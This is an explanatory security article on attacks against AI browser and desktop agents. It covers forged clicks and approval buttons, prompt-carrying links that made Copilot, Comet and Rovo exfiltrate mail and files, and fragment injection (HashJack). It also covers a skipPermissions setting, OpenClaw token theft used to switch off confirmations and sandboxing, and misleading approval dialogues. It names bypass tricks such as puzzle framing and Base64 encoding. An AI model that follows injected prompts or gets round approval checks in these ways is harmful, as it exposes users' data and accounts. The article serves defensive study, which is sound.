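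In Weizman's test, a script opened Dispatch in the page and sent Claude four prompts he had written to get it to install a package (a bundle of ready-made code) from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript software. Claude hesitated because the package was unfamiliar, but a follow-up message that appeared to come from the user reassured it.

Claude also asked for permission before it acted, but its requests appeared as buttons in the web page, and once a second the script clicked any button labelled "Allow". Claude then installed the package, and the package's installation script opened the Calculator app. Researchers often open Calculator to show, without doing harm, that they can run a program on someone's computer. A malicious package could have stolen files or installed a back door, as far as Claude's permissions there allowed.

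Claude's safeguards operated in this test. The model questioned the package, and the software paused for approval. But the attacker controlled the page through which Claude received its answers, so the script could both reassure Claude and click to approve. Manifold's script could forge only the request, while the script in ThisBash also forged the user's consent.

For the attack to work, the user must have the malicious extension installed, be signed in to both claude.ai and Claude Desktop, and have Dispatch turned on. The computer must also be awake, with the desktop application open. Weizman ran the browser and Claude Desktop on the same machine. He argues that the extension could also reach a different computer signed in to the same Claude account, since Dispatch exists to connect devices. An employee who uses one personal account at home and on a work laptop could then expose the laptop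 through an extension in the home browser. Forever Security described this version but did not demonstrate it. The company says it has seen customers' work computers signed in to personal accounts with cross-device Dispatch turned on. It sells security for such computers, so it has a commercial interest in the scenario. It reports no real attacks.

Weizman's company reported the flaw on 14 May, a week before Manifold's report. The company says Anthropic accepted its report as valid on 19 May and closed it as a duplicate of an issue Anthropic had already found internally. The researchers say Anthropic told them on 13 October that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October.

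Anthropic seems to have missed that target. When The Hacker News checked on 6 November, the help page for Dispatch did not mention a retirement. According to the page, the feature was closed to new users, but existing users on some plans "can keep using it for now". Those users were apparently still exposed. Forever Security says that other Claude features that let a website direct an agent on the user's computer allow the same attack, although its write-up includes no test of them.

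### What one more line of code would stop

Manifold proposes a check at the start of the listener that rejects any click whose isTrusted flag is false. This check would have blocked Manifold's own demonstration. An attacker's script could not easily bypass it, because no script can set the flag to true and the listener runs in an isolated world, where other scripts cannot alter its code. The check would be a minor inconvenience for people who navigate by keyboard using extensions that click links by script, since they would have to press this one button another way.

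The repair assumes that a trusted click comes from a person, which is not always true. Chrome has a debugging interface, intended for developers' tools, through which a program can make the browser produce mouse clicks that are marked as trusted. Claude in Chrome uses this interface for its own clicks, so a website can't distinguish Claude from its user by checking isTrusted. An attacker's extension could use the interface too, but it would need Chrome's "debugger" permission, which allows much more than running a script on claude.ai. Chrome also displays a notice while an extension is debugging a page. The check would still reject scripted clicks from extensions without this permission.

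It is easier for an attacker to trick the user into making a real click. The attacker controls the button in Manifold's attack and can give it any label, or make it invisible and stretch it across the page. The user's next click would then start the Gmail task, and isTrusted would be true. This is a form of clickjacking, which tricks people into clicking something they did not mean to click. The one-line repair is an improvement because the attack would need one ordinary click from the user, but the user is likely to click on the page anyway. A thorough repair would also remove the button from the web page and let users start these tasks only from the side panel, so scripts on the page would have no button to imitate.

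Checking isTrusted would help less against ThisBash, because the "Allow" buttons and their listeners belong to the web page, and a script running in the page's main world can interfere with the page's own code. Weizman found that a logged-in session could also reach Dispatch's API, the interface through which programs send it requests, so a script might in principle send the same approval as the button without any click to check. A safer design would show the request where scripts on the page cannot answer it, such as in a desktop application window, and accept an answer only from there.

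### Whether a rogue extension has already won

All these attacks begin with hostile code on claude.ai, usually from an extension that the user installed. How much the flaws in Claude matter depends on what the extension could do without Claude. A common objection is that they hardly matter, because a user with a malicious extension is already compromised.

| What the user has allowed | What the extension can do alone | What it gains through Claude |
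| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to every website | Read and change the user's mail and other pages | Little further access to websites |
| Access to claude.ai only | Read and change the Claude website | A way to start one of nine tasks, including one in Gmail |
| Access to claude.ai only, with Dispatch turned on | Nothing outside the browser | Commands on the computer, through Claude Desktop |

The objection is strongest for an extension with access to every website, because it can read the inbox directly and has little need for Claude. An attacker may still prefer to use Claude because the theft would be harder to notice. According to TechRadar, the researchers warn that browser activity and network connections can look normal while an AI tool carries out unauthorised actions.

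It is much weaker for an extension with access to claude.ai alone. Such an extension can do real harm, since people discuss private matters with Claude, but Chrome would not let it run a script on Gmail, and the warning the user saw at installation did not mention Gmail. LayerX made this argument about ClaudeBleed. According to Shrivastava's summary in *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix*, an untrusted extension could use the access the user had granted to Claude, which weakens the separation Chrome maintains between extensions.

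An extension that starts the Gmail task cannot read the result in the side panel, but that limit may have weakened in August. Anthropic announced that users can continue a conversation from Chrome in Claude's web app at claude.ai. If that conversation includes Claude's summary of the inbox, an extension with access to the site could read it. If the web app also displays approval requests for the browser task, a script might be able to click them, as in ThisBash. Both possibilities follow from moving a conversation out of a protected panel and into a web page, but no published test has examined either.

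ThisBash gives the clearest answer to the objection. An ordinary extension cannot run commands on the user's computer, however many websites it can read, but through Dispatch it could. Weizman concedes that an extension which reads sensitive pages and uses the victim's logged-in sessions is "already a serious compromise", but argues that permission to interact with a website should not bring permission to execute commands. This is persuasive because browsers have extensive protections to keep web code away from the rest of the computer. The extension in his test did not have to defeat them, since Claude Desktop was already running outside the browser and accepted instructions from the page.

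The objection is also weaker because many people install malicious extensions. In February 2026 LayerX described a campaign called AiFrame, in which 30 extensions posed as AI assistants and together had more than 260,000 users. *Fake AI Chrome Extensions Exposed 260,000 Users, Targeting Gmail* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the extensions embedded content from remote servers, which also controlled part of their behaviour. An operator with that control can change what an extension does after people install it. The victims were looking for AI tools, so some may well have used Claude too.

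AiFrame shows that people install such extensions, but not that anyone has forged a click in Claude. LayerX, which sells protection against malicious extensions, reported 260,000 installations, and the number of people who lost data may be far lower. The campaign also partly supports the objection, because its extensions targeted Gmail, apparently without using anyone else's agent. An attacker who can persuade people to grant broad access does not need Claude. A forged click is more useful to an attacker whose extension has narrow permissions, which users and reviewers are less likely to question.

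Google now has clearer grounds to remove such extensions. *Chrome Web Store policy updates* (Walton, 2026) announced a ban on extensions designed to circumvent "safety guardrails, usage restrictions, or other protective measures" in AI services, with enforcement from 1 August. An extension built to forge clicks on Claude's onboarding button would probably violate the ban. But Google has to detect the extension before removing it, and a developer can add the offending code in a later update. The ban also doesn't change how Chrome treats clicks, so Anthropic still has to reject scripted ones itself.

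## Links that carry a prompt into the assistant

Forging a message or a click requires an attacker to run code on a page that the agent trusts, but sending a crafted link does not. Many AI assistants accept a prompt as part of a web address, so anyone who persuades a user to open a link may be able to choose the assistant's first instruction. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used such links to take mail, calendar entries and documents from Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft's Copilot and Atlassian's Rovo. Comet is a browser agent and the tested Copilot and Rovo products run as websites, but all of them act with the logged-in user's access. Ordinary companies have also used such links to get assistants to recommend them.

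### What a web address can carry

The path follows the host in a web address and usually identifies a page. A question mark then introduces the query, a list of named values called parameters. Search engines commonly put the search terms in a parameter named q. The fragment comes last, after a hash sign, and usually points to a place on the page, such as a heading. The browser sends the path and the query to the web server, but not the fragment.

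AI assistants adopted the q parameter from search engines, and it has several legitimate uses. A browser can pass an assistant whatever the user types in the address bar. A colleague can share a prompt as a link, and a publisher can add a "Summarise with AI" button that opens the reader's assistant with a request to summarise the article. Microsoft (2026) lists prompt parameters for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. Some agents also accept parameters that change their permissions.

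### Filling the box or submitting it

An assistant that receives a prompt in a link can put the text in its input box, where the user can read it and decide whether to send it. It can also submit the text immediately, in which case the user's only decision was to open the link, before seeing the prompt.

Microsoft's consumer assistant, Copilot Personal, submitted the text in a link's q parameter as a prompt when a user opened the link, according to *Reprompt* (2026), a report from Varonis, which sells data security software. Microsoft had patched the flaw by the time Varonis published the report in January 2026.

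By then Varonis had found another way to do the same thing, which it reported to Microsoft in December 2025. *CoSnitch* (Varonis, 2026) describes how the q parameter only filled the prompt box, while a second, undocumented parameter submitted the text as the page loaded. Varonis does not explain why q behaved differently in its two reports, though Microsoft may have changed it in between.

The researchers learned of the hidden parameter by repeatedly asking Copilot why a link could not run a prompt automatically. In one answer, Copilot named the parameter and said Microsoft had disabled it. Language models often invent details about their own software, so the answer was weak evidence by itself, but when the researchers built the link it described, the prompt ran. A rule that links may only fill the prompt box must therefore cover every parameter the page still accepts, including any its developers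 believe they have disabled.

### From the link to the attacker's server

Starting the assistant does not by itself give the attacker any data, because the answer appears on the user's screen. The attacker also needs the assistant to send the data somewhere.

In Reprompt, the prompt told Copilot to insert personal details into a web address on the attacker's server and then open that address. Copilot usually refused to open an address without a good reason, and it could remove sensitive data from the address first. Varonis got past the refusal by presenting the request as a puzzle. The data removal covered only the first attempt. When the researchers had Copilot twice open an address containing a secret phrase, it removed the phrase the first time but sent it the second time.

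The server's replies could contain further instructions, each based on what Copilot had already sent. Varonis used these instructions to ask for the user's location and a summary of the last conversation, and the exchange continued even if the user closed the tab. Inspecting the original link would not have revealed what the attacker would eventually request.

Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses, but Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a similar flaw in that version's search page. The page expected search terms in the q parameter, but Copilot also followed any instructions it found there. The researchers' prompt had Copilot find an email and put its title into the address of an image. Microsoft's software turned any HTML in a finished answer into harmless text, but the browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it and requested the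 image before that step ran.

Microsoft also restricted which sites the page could load images from, but Bing was on the approved list, and its image search would fetch a picture from any address. The browser contacted Bing, and Bing contacted the attacker's server with the email's title in the address. A title can be enough to cause serious harm, because some services put login codes in email titles.

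LayerX's attack on Comet, called CometJacking, came before all of these. LayerX reported it to Perplexity in August 2025 and published it in October. Besides the prompt, the link carried a parameter that affected where the assistant looked for information. LayerX found that any unrecognised value made the assistant consult its memory of the user instead of searching the web. A safer design would have rejected such values rather than giving access to the more private source.

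LayerX's prompts then had the assistant collect the user's email or calendar invitations and send them to an outside server. Perplexity had checks to stop sensitive data from leaving, but they missed data encoded in Base64, a standard format that anyone can decode. In a statement to The Hacker News (2025), LayerX's head of security research called the encoding "trivial obfuscation".

Rovo, the AI assistant from the workplace software company Atlassian, took less effort to attack. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) calls its protections against untrusted prompts "almost non-existent". The attacker did not need to know where the victim worked, because Atlassian automatically sent users to their own organisation if the link left out the organisation's identifier. One link could therefore work against employees of many companies. In *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence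 / Rovo)*, the original bug report, a researcher who goes by loacker disguised the theft as a request for help identifying a picture.

| Attack | Product | What the assistant could reach | Vendor's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CometJacking | Comet | Its memory of the user, connected email and calendar | Rejected the report as "Not Applicable" |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Profile details, past conversations, recent files | Patched by January 2026 |
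| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot search | Work email, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive files | Patched; listed as CVE-2026-42824 and rated critical |
| RovoBlast | Rovo | Jira, Confluence and connected services such as Slack | Paid $6,000; fixed in July 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Connected Gmail, Google Drive, calendar and OneDrive | Patched on 18 August 2026 |

CoSnitch has the best independent support. On the day of the patch, Microsoft published an advisory on a Copilot flaw, which it rated critical and scored 8.8 out of 10. It listed no known exploitation. The advisory does not use the name CoSnitch, but its date and product match, and it credits a Varonis researcher. It also credits a Microsoft employee and a third person with no listed employer, which suggests that others found the flaw separately. For Rovo, loacker's report records Atlassian's acceptance and the bounty.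 Both flaws were fixed about eight months after they were reported.

The evidence for CometJacking comes from LayerX's own tests. Perplexity told LayerX that it could not identify any security impact, and CyberInsider reports that it gave this answer to two separate submissions, one on the injected prompt and one on the data theft. CyberInsider also calls the attack "zero-click", which overstates it, since the user has to open the link or a page that redirects to it.

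### Summarise buttons that write to memory

These were all demonstrations by researchers, but other people also use prompt-carrying links, mostly for marketing. Many assistants have a memory that carries facts and preferences from one conversation to the next. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts designed to write promotional claims to this memory. The prompts came from 31 legitimate companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. One of the companies sold security products.

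A typical link sat behind a "Summarise with AI" button and carried a prompt to summarise the article and then remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included whole paragraphs of advertising copy. The researchers traced the practice to free tools that generate these buttons. The makers promote the tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

The figures are counts of attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked the links or how many assistants stored the text, and it says the effect varied between products and over time. The number of companies doing this could be much higher, because the count comes from email and the buttons appear mostly on websites. Microsoft has an interest in the subject because it sells both Copilot and tools for detecting these links, although its findings also reflect poorly on AI assistants.

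Varonis's CoSnitch research also shows that outsiders can write to an assistant's memory. Varonis planted hidden instructions in a web page, and when a user asked Copilot for a summary, it added the attacker's text to its permanent memory. The attack used prompt injection rather than a forged request, but the effect on memory is the same. The entry stays until the user finds it in the settings and deletes it, even if they change their passwords.

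The harm from a planted recommendation is harder to measure than the harm from a stolen email. Microsoft gives a hypothetical example of a finance chief who clicks a summary button and, weeks later, asks the same assistant to compare cloud suppliers. It identifies no real decision that a planted memory changed. Blocking suspicious outgoing requests might have stopped the data thefts, but it would not stop a planted recommendation, because no data leaves the assistant.

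Requiring the user to press Enter before a prompt runs may not help much either. Someone who has just clicked a summary button expects to see a request for a summary, and could easily press Enter without reading as far as the sentence about trusted sources. Microsoft describes the prompts both as filling the input box and as running automatically, so it is unclear how often users had a chance to stop them.

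### The comparison with cross-site request forgery

A prompt in a link exploits a logged-in session in much the same way as cross-site request forgery, an attack web developers have dealt with for more than twenty years. In that attack, a link or page from one site makes the user's browser send a request to another site where the user is logged in, such as a request to change the account's email address.

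A forged prompt can do considerably more damage than a forged web request because it can combine everything the assistant is able to do, while a forged web request can use only the functions that the site offers. The same-origin policy also normally prevents the attacker from reading the response to a forged web request, whereas the assistant reads the results of a forged prompt and, in the cases above, sent them to the attacker. In Reprompt, the attacker could even examine each result before choosing the next instruction.

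The usual defence is an anti-forgery token, a secret that a website puts in its own pages. It works for forms that people should submit only from the site itself, but prompt links are meant to come from outside, whether from a colleague's message, the browser's address bar or a publisher's button. Requiring a token in each link would block all of these along with the attacker's links.

A token also offers little protection if the assistant's own page reads the prompt from the link and submits it, because that request would carry a valid token, just as it would if the user had typed the prompt.

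A better fit for the problem is the older web design principle that opening a link should only retrieve a page, and anything with consequences should need a separate action by the user. A bank could let other sites link to its payment form, even with the amount filled in, as long as the customer still has to press the button. An assistant follows this principle if a link only fills its input box, but breaks it if the link also submits the prompt, because the user then instructs the assistant just by opening the link.

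### Comparing the repairs

The simplest defense is never to submit a prompt from a link automatically. Atlassian seems to have made at least this change, since loacker confirmed after the fix that crafted links no longer insert and run an attacker's instructions. Requiring the user to press one key to submit the prompt would have prevented all five data thefts from happening on a single click.

Safety then depends on the user recognising a bad prompt. Varonis sensibly advises people to read pre-filled prompts before running them, but its own attack shows the limits of this advice. The visible text was a confusing puzzle about a bird, and the most intrusive requests came later from the attacker's server. A careful reader might have found the puzzle odd without realising that it could expose a private conversation.

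The assistant can also mark the prompt as coming from a link. Varonis found that Rovo showed no warning or label identifying the source of the text. A label would help an attentive user, but the mark is more useful if the software keeps it after the user presses Enter. A classifier that checks the agent's actions against the user's request can then be stricter when the request came from a link. The classifier has to stay strict for the whole task, because Copilot's safeguard in Reprompt failed on the second request.

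The strongest of the three repairs is to withhold tools and memory until the user confirms a specific use of them. The assistant could still answer a general question or summarize a public article when a link supplies the prompt. Before reading email or saving something to memory, it would have to name that action and wait for the user to confirm. According to Varonis, the designers of Copilot's connectors had assumed that users themselves start each use of a connector, and a confirmation would make that assumption true. Users could also notice the marketing prompts, because the request to save a recommendation would appear separately from the summary.

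This repair is the most inconvenient, because a shared prompt that summarizes the week's meetings would need an extra confirmation each time. People who use such prompts daily may start to approve them without reading. An assistant could interrupt less by asking only when a prompt from a link needs private data or makes a lasting change. It would still have to limit the web addresses it opens, since each of the data thefts ended with a request to an outside server.

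### HashJack: instructions after the hash sign

An attacker can also put instructions in the fragment, the part of the address after the hash sign. Simonovich (2025) described this technique in *HashJack*, written for the network security company Cato Networks. The link leads to a genuine website, and the page loads normally. If the user then asks the browser's assistant about the page, the browser gives the model the full address along with the page's content, and the model may follow the instructions in the fragment.

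This is prompt injection, because the user typed and submitted the question. For the same reason, none of the repairs above addresses it directly. The website's owner cannot detect the attack either, because the fragment never reaches the server or its logs.

Simonovich tested the technique on mock websites, including a bank and a drug company. In Comet, Copilot in Edge and Gemini in Chrome, the assistant displayed false information from the link, such as a wrong dose for a medicine. Edge asked for confirmation before opening a link in the answer, and Chrome often turned such links into Google searches. Only Comet sent data out, passing account details to the attacker's server in the background when the user asked about a loan. The same prompts did not work on Claude in Chrome or OpenAI's Atlas, though Simonovich does not explain why.

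Of the three affected companies, Microsoft confirmed the problem in September 2025 and reported a fix on 27 October. Google reproduced the behaviour but classed it as intended and of low severity, and had not changed it when Simonovich published on 25 November. Google's assistant did not send any data or act on the page, which makes the company's view easier to defend, but a false medicine dose or a fake bank telephone number can still hurt someone who trusts the site on the screen.

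Bugcrowd, which handled the HashJack report for Perplexity, closed it on 19 August as "Not Applicable" and reopened it two days later after Simonovich supplied more examples. On 10 October Perplexity acknowledged that it had mishandled the case, which then received the highest severity rating. It completed a fix on 18 November. LayerX had received the same "Not Applicable" verdict on CometJacking after reporting it in late August. Given the reversal on HashJack, Perplexity's dismissal is weak evidence that CometJacking was harmless, though the reversal does not prove LayerX right.

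A browser maker can stop HashJack by removing the fragment from the address before the model receives it. The assistant would lose a little context on sites that use the fragment to record which part of a page is open. If the assistant needs that context, the browser can pass the fragment to the model as untrusted page content, but the model might still follow instructions in it.

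## Addresses and settings that switch off permission checks

A web address can carry settings as well as a prompt. In May 2026, Manifold Security told Anthropic that a parameter in the address of Claude's side panel made the panel start with its permission checks off. Manifold did not show that an attacker could set the parameter, although LayerX had claimed two weeks earlier that a rogue extension could start a session with the checks off. In OpenClaw, another AI assistant, a researcher used a link to gain access to the approval settings and turned them off.

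### Where an agent records what it may do

An agent has to keep a record, called its permission state, of whether it must ask before acting. The record holds the current mode and any approvals the user has already given. *Claude for Chrome Extension Internals (v1.0.56)* (sshh12, 2026), by a developer outside Anthropic who read the extension's code, describes how Claude in Chrome handles this state. A component called the PermissionManager checks it each time the model requests a tool, such as a click. If the user has already approved the action, the tool runs. Otherwise the panel displays a dialogue and waits. If the user refuses, the model receives an error.

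The extension deletes a one-time approval after use and keeps approval for a whole site until the user revokes it. In autonomous mode, named "skip_all_permission_checks" in the code, the PermissionManager approves everything.

The user chooses the permission mode from a menu in the prompt box and can revoke site approvals on the extension's settings page. Approving a plan also approves the sites it lists. Company administrators can block sites regardless of what the user has allowed. The extension's own code can change the mode and site approvals because it has to store the user's choices. Anthropic's rule that Claude needs explicit permission to change permission settings applies to what Claude does during a task, not to how the panel starts.

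The PermissionManager reads the state before every action, but the panel sets the mode when it opens. In the newer panel, a user's choice of mode also carries over to future sessions. An attacker who changes the mode may gain approval for everything Claude does from then on, rather than for the one action or site that a single forged approval covers.

### The skipPermissions parameter

The side panel is a web page inside the extension, so it has an address that can carry parameters. Manifold found that if the parameter skipPermissions is set to true, the panel starts in the mode that approves everything, without the user clicking anything or seeing a consent screen. A red banner warns that Claude can now take most actions online, but The Hacker News reports that it appears only once the session is running. The user can still stop Claude then, which cancels any pending actions but does not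 reverse an email already sent.

Anthropic said the extension sets the parameter only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. Scheduling is the feature that best fits this description. In the version sshh12 examined, users could save a prompt and have the extension run it daily, weekly, monthly or annually, using Chrome's alarm function. The user may be away from the computer when the alarm goes off, in which case an approval box would leave the task waiting and the banner would be of little use.

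Anthropic closed the report as "informative", which bug bounty programmes use for reports they don't think need a fix. The Hacker News inspected version 1.0.80 and confirmed Manifold's claim that the panel reads the parameter and switches mode. But it found no direct way for an outsider to set the parameter, because only the extension can build the address. Manifold accepted this limit, and IT-Branschen reports that the researchers said an attack would need a further vulnerability. Techlicious described both of Manifold's findings as flaws that let a rogue extension obtain Gmail data, though an outsider could not do this with the parameter alone.

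Anthropic's explanation is incomplete because, even if only the extension can build the address, someone else may be able to make it do so, just as the user in Hardy's story got the compiler to overwrite the billing file. The panel does not check why the parameter is there, so its safety depends on all the code that can open it, including any that Anthropic adds later.

### What LayerX reported about version 1.0.70

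LayerX's ClaudeBleed report claims that the attack still worked against this version in autonomous mode. LayerX's extension could detect whether Claude was working and whether that mode was on, so an attacker could wait for a suitable moment.

LayerX also claims that its extension could open a separate side panel that behaved as if it were in autonomous mode, even when the user had chosen ask mode. LayerX blames Anthropic for not verifying how a privileged session starts. If this is right, turning off "Act without asking", as Malwarebytes later advised, would not have been enough in version 1.0.70, because the new session would have ignored the user's setting.

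This seems to contradict Anthropic's position and The Hacker News' finding, but the parties were discussing different versions.

| Version | Who examined it | What they reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0.70, released 6 May | LayerX | A rogue extension could start a session without approvals, whatever mode the user had chosen |
| 1.0.72, reported 21 May | Manifold | The panel's address could turn off approvals, but an attacker would need another flaw to set it |
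| 1.0.80, released 7 July | Manifold and The Hacker News | The panel still read the parameter, with no direct remote route to it |

By version 1.0.72, Anthropic had restricted outside callers to the nine stored tasks, and the same change may have closed LayerX's route. For example, a message from claude.ai may have been able to influence the panel's address in 1.0.70 but only to select a task in 1.0.72, in which case all the accounts would be correct. LayerX may instead have used a different route that the later inspections missed. Its report does not name a parameter or describe the message it sent, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right.

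The evidence for LayerX's route is also thin. The company published a video in which its extension gets Claude, in version 1.0.70, to share a Google Drive file named "Top Secret". In describing the video, LayerX does not say whether the user had already turned on autonomous mode. If so, the video demonstrates only the less surprising claim. Shrivastava's news report relies on LayerX and on coverage by CSO Online, and mentions no independent test. Anthropic's quoted reply to LayerX dates from 28 April, before version 1.0.70 existed, so it is not evidence for or against the claim. Someone with a copy of that version could settle much of the dispute by tracing which outside messages affect how the panel opens.

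No one has publicly demonstrated such a route in version 1.0.72 or later. The July findings do not show whether the newer Cowork panel accepts a similar parameter. According to Anthropic, Enterprise customers that have not yet enabled Cowork still have the classic panel.

### Bugs that would expose the parameter

This is a latent flaw, meaning that attackers cannot yet reach it. The Hacker News lists three kinds of bug that could later expose it. Developers might add a message handler that accepts an address from a web page and opens it in the panel. A change to the code that builds the panel might let outside data into the panel's address. Or the extension's options page might have a cross-site scripting flaw that lets an attacker open the panel with the parameter set.

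The options page is the least convincing example, because a script running there would be part of the extension and could probably use the extension's debugger permission to click and type without Claude. The parameter matters more if a bug lets an outsider influence the panel's address but not run code inside the extension.

Such bugs are plausible, given this extension's history. ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed both used a message channel that accepted more than it should have. Hand (2026), in *How we hijacked a browser through Claude's Chrome extension*, describes another way in. While examining a workstation, he noticed a named pipe, a channel that Windows programs use to exchange data, whose name suggested that it connected Claude to the browser. It was open to the "Everyone" group, and he could find no documentation for its protocol. Hand works for Origin, which sells software for monitoring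 AI agents. His finding does not involve skipPermissions, but it shows that reviewing the messages from claude.ai would not have covered every way into the extension.

The parameter is more serious when combined with the forged click. In ask mode, the forged click alone only brings up the approval box. If a new bug let it set the parameter too, Claude would read the user's mail without asking, even if the user had never turned on autonomous mode. By Manifold's scores, the "informative" finding could therefore turn a high-severity flaw into a critical one.

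Anthropic can reasonably reply that all large programs contain functions that would be dangerous if attackers could call them, and that a company cannot treat each one as a vulnerability. The label is defensible if it describes only what an attacker could do with the parameter alone. It is a less convincing reason to leave the code unchanged, because the known forged click already reaches the code that opens the panel.

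### OpenClaw: from a link to the approval settings

OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, is an open-source AI assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. Users manage it through a web page called the Control UI, though it is not itself a browser agent. The page connects to the gateway, a server that controls the assistant, and sends it a token, which is a stored secret proving that the user may give orders.

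The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that the page also accepted a link parameter naming the gateway to connect to. The page did not check the parameter, and as soon as it loaded, it connected to the server named in the link and sent the token. An attacker could therefore get the token by having the user open a link that named the attacker's server.

Many users had set their gateway to accept connections only from the same computer, but this did not protect them. The victim's browser ran on that computer, and the gateway did not check which website had started a connection, so the attacker's page could connect through the browser and log in with the stolen token.

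The token included the right to change the approval settings. Mav Levin, the researcher at depthfirst who found the flaw, used the token to turn off requests for user confirmation. He then made the assistant's commands run directly on the computer instead of in a container, an isolated environment meant to limit damage. He did not have to find a weakness in either protection, according to depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)*: "I can simply use the API to disable the safety features."

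Levin told The Hacker News that those protections were meant to contain a model that had been misled, for example by prompt injection, and that users might wrongly expect them to help against this attack too. Here the attacker gave orders with the user's own credential, so the model did not have to be misled.

The evidence for the OpenClaw flaw is much stronger than the evidence for LayerX's claim. In an advisory, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, confirmed the flaw, which has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. SonicWall's *From Token Theft to Full System Takeover* demonstrates the token theft with a publicly available exploit. SonicWall sells network security products, but its analysis also covers the code that fixes the flaw.

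Version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January, requires the user to confirm any change of gateway before the token leaves the browser, but this relies on the user to recognise a suspicious server. Later versions also make the gateway check the origin of each connection, which works even if the user pays no attention. According to SonicWall, the gateway now accepts a connection if its origin matches the gateway's own host, if both are on the same computer, or if the origin is on an approved list. Neither fix removes the token's power to turn off approvals, so someone who steals it another way might still do so.

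OSV's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) records that, before version 2026.2.14, one of the assistant's own tools also accepted a replacement gateway address without enough restrictions. An attacker had to be able to call that tool, but the confirmation added for links did not cover those calls.

The model could also change protected settings. OpenClaw had a guard to prevent this, but it missed several settings, including the policy for isolating commands. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37322 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) explains that a model influenced by prompt injection could change these settings permanently if it had access to an owner-only tool. OpenClaw fixed the flaw, which the entry rates as medium severity, in version 2026.4.20. Listing the few settings a model may change is safer than listing those it may not, because any setting the developers forget stays protected.

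### Who may loosen the rules

These flaws suggest that designers must not let a request set the level of approval it requires. Otherwise, whoever writes the request also decides whether the user gets to review it. This applies equally to address parameters, message fields and tool calls from the model.

It is safe to let a request add approval steps, though. sshh12 found that Claude in Chrome already has a category of sites where it always asks for approval and never offers a lasting one. In the "Automatically approve" mode, Claude goes back to asking about each step if the safety check keeps blocking its actions. An attacker who triggered either of these would only cause more approval prompts. But loosening the rules should require the user to act somewhere that web pages and links cannot reach, such as the menu in the side panel.

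Manifold proposes that the panel stop reading its permission mode from the address and start every session in ask mode. The first change is hard to object to. The second would inconvenience users who deliberately chose another mode, and it would defeat the purpose of unattended tasks. For example, someone who schedules an inbox summary for seven each morning would find a request for approval instead.

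Anthropic could keep unattended tasks by storing the user's approval with each task. When the user schedules the inbox summary, the extension would ask which sites and actions the task may use, and save the answer in its own storage, where web pages and other extensions cannot change it. At seven o'clock, the extension would pass the panel only the task's identifier, and the panel would look up what the user approved. An attacker who forged the identifier could start the summary early but could not substitute another prompt or give the task access to other sites. The classic panel's plans already limit Claude in a similar way.

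This design would make scheduled tasks less flexible. If the mail provider moved its login page, the task would stop until the user approved the new site. Planted instructions would remain a danger, because the task reads messages from strangers while nobody is watching. Running it under "Automatically approve" would add a check on each action, though the user's summary would be late if Claude paused to ask. Stored approvals should expire, since a user who schedules a yearly task may well have forgotten by the next run what they allowed.

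## Why an approval dialogue can fail even when it appears

An attacker can change an agent's permission settings to stop the approval dialogue from appearing, but some attacks succeed even when it appears. In several, the agent paused, received an answer and then did something its user had never agreed to. The answer came either from a script or from a user who was misled by the dialogue or barely looked at it.

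### What a valid approval requires

Suppose an agent is about to email a file to the user's accountant, and its software records a "yes". That answer protects the user only if a real person gave it and the approval dialogue accurately showed what the agent was going to do, including the exact file and address rather than just "send an email". The answer must also arrive before the agent sends the file, and it should work only once so that the agent cannot reuse it for another file or recipient. The software may record the same "yes" even when these conditions aren't met, so a record of approval does not prove that the user consented.

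### Confirmations that no person gave

In ClaudeBleed, a script on claude.ai sent prompts to Claude in Chrome. Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as sending an email, but LayerX found that its script could give that confirmation too. The script sent a general message of agreement repeatedly until Claude went ahead, even when Claude had asked for a specific reply. LayerX does not report how many messages this took or how often the approach failed.

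LayerX describes the confirmation as "state-based, not intent-based". Claude treated an action as approved once the conversation contained enough agreement, and nothing tied that agreement to a particular email or recipient. The confirmations also reached Claude through the same channel as the original order, so anyone who could forge the order could also forge the confirmations.

A button avoids this problem if ordinary code, rather than the model, waits for the click. The button must also be somewhere other scripts can't reach it, such as Claude's side panel. In ThisBash, other scripts could reach the button.

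### Labels that mislead the model

A browser agent works out what a button does from the page's text, structure and screenshots. LayerX used this to get past safeguards that had consistently blocked some actions, such as sharing a company's Google Drive files with outsiders. Its script removed words such as "private" from the page and relabelled the sharing button as a request for feedback. It then told Claude to click the button with that label. This looked harmless to Claude, but the button still ran the website's sharing function, so the click shared the file.

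An altered label on a page can defeat approval even if no one forges the user's answer. If the label makes an action look harmless, the agent may not show a dialogue at all. If it does, and the model writes the description from the page's text, the dialogue will repeat the false label. A careful user could then share a private file by approving what looks like a request for feedback.

LayerX does not explain how its extension relabelled the Google Drive page. An extension with access to claude.ai alone could not have done this directly, so this part of the attack may have required broader access than the rest.

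### Forged dialogues

An attacker can also choose much of the text that the user sees in a genuine approval box. The application security company Checkmarx calls this dialogue forging, or "Lies-in-the-Loop". Security Boulevard's *Checkmarx Surfaces Lies-in-the-Middle Attack to Compromise AI Tools* (2025) covered the first report that September. The tests used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which can run commands on the user's computer and at the time asked for approval by default.

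In Checkmarx's *Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop*, researchers planted instructions in a bug report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and then asked Claude Code to deal with the report. The instructions led Claude to propose a command followed by a long passage of harmless-looking text. The approval box contained the whole command, but the text pushed the dangerous part off the top of the window. The user saw what looked like a proposed security fix and pressed Enter, which in the demonstration opened the Calculator app.

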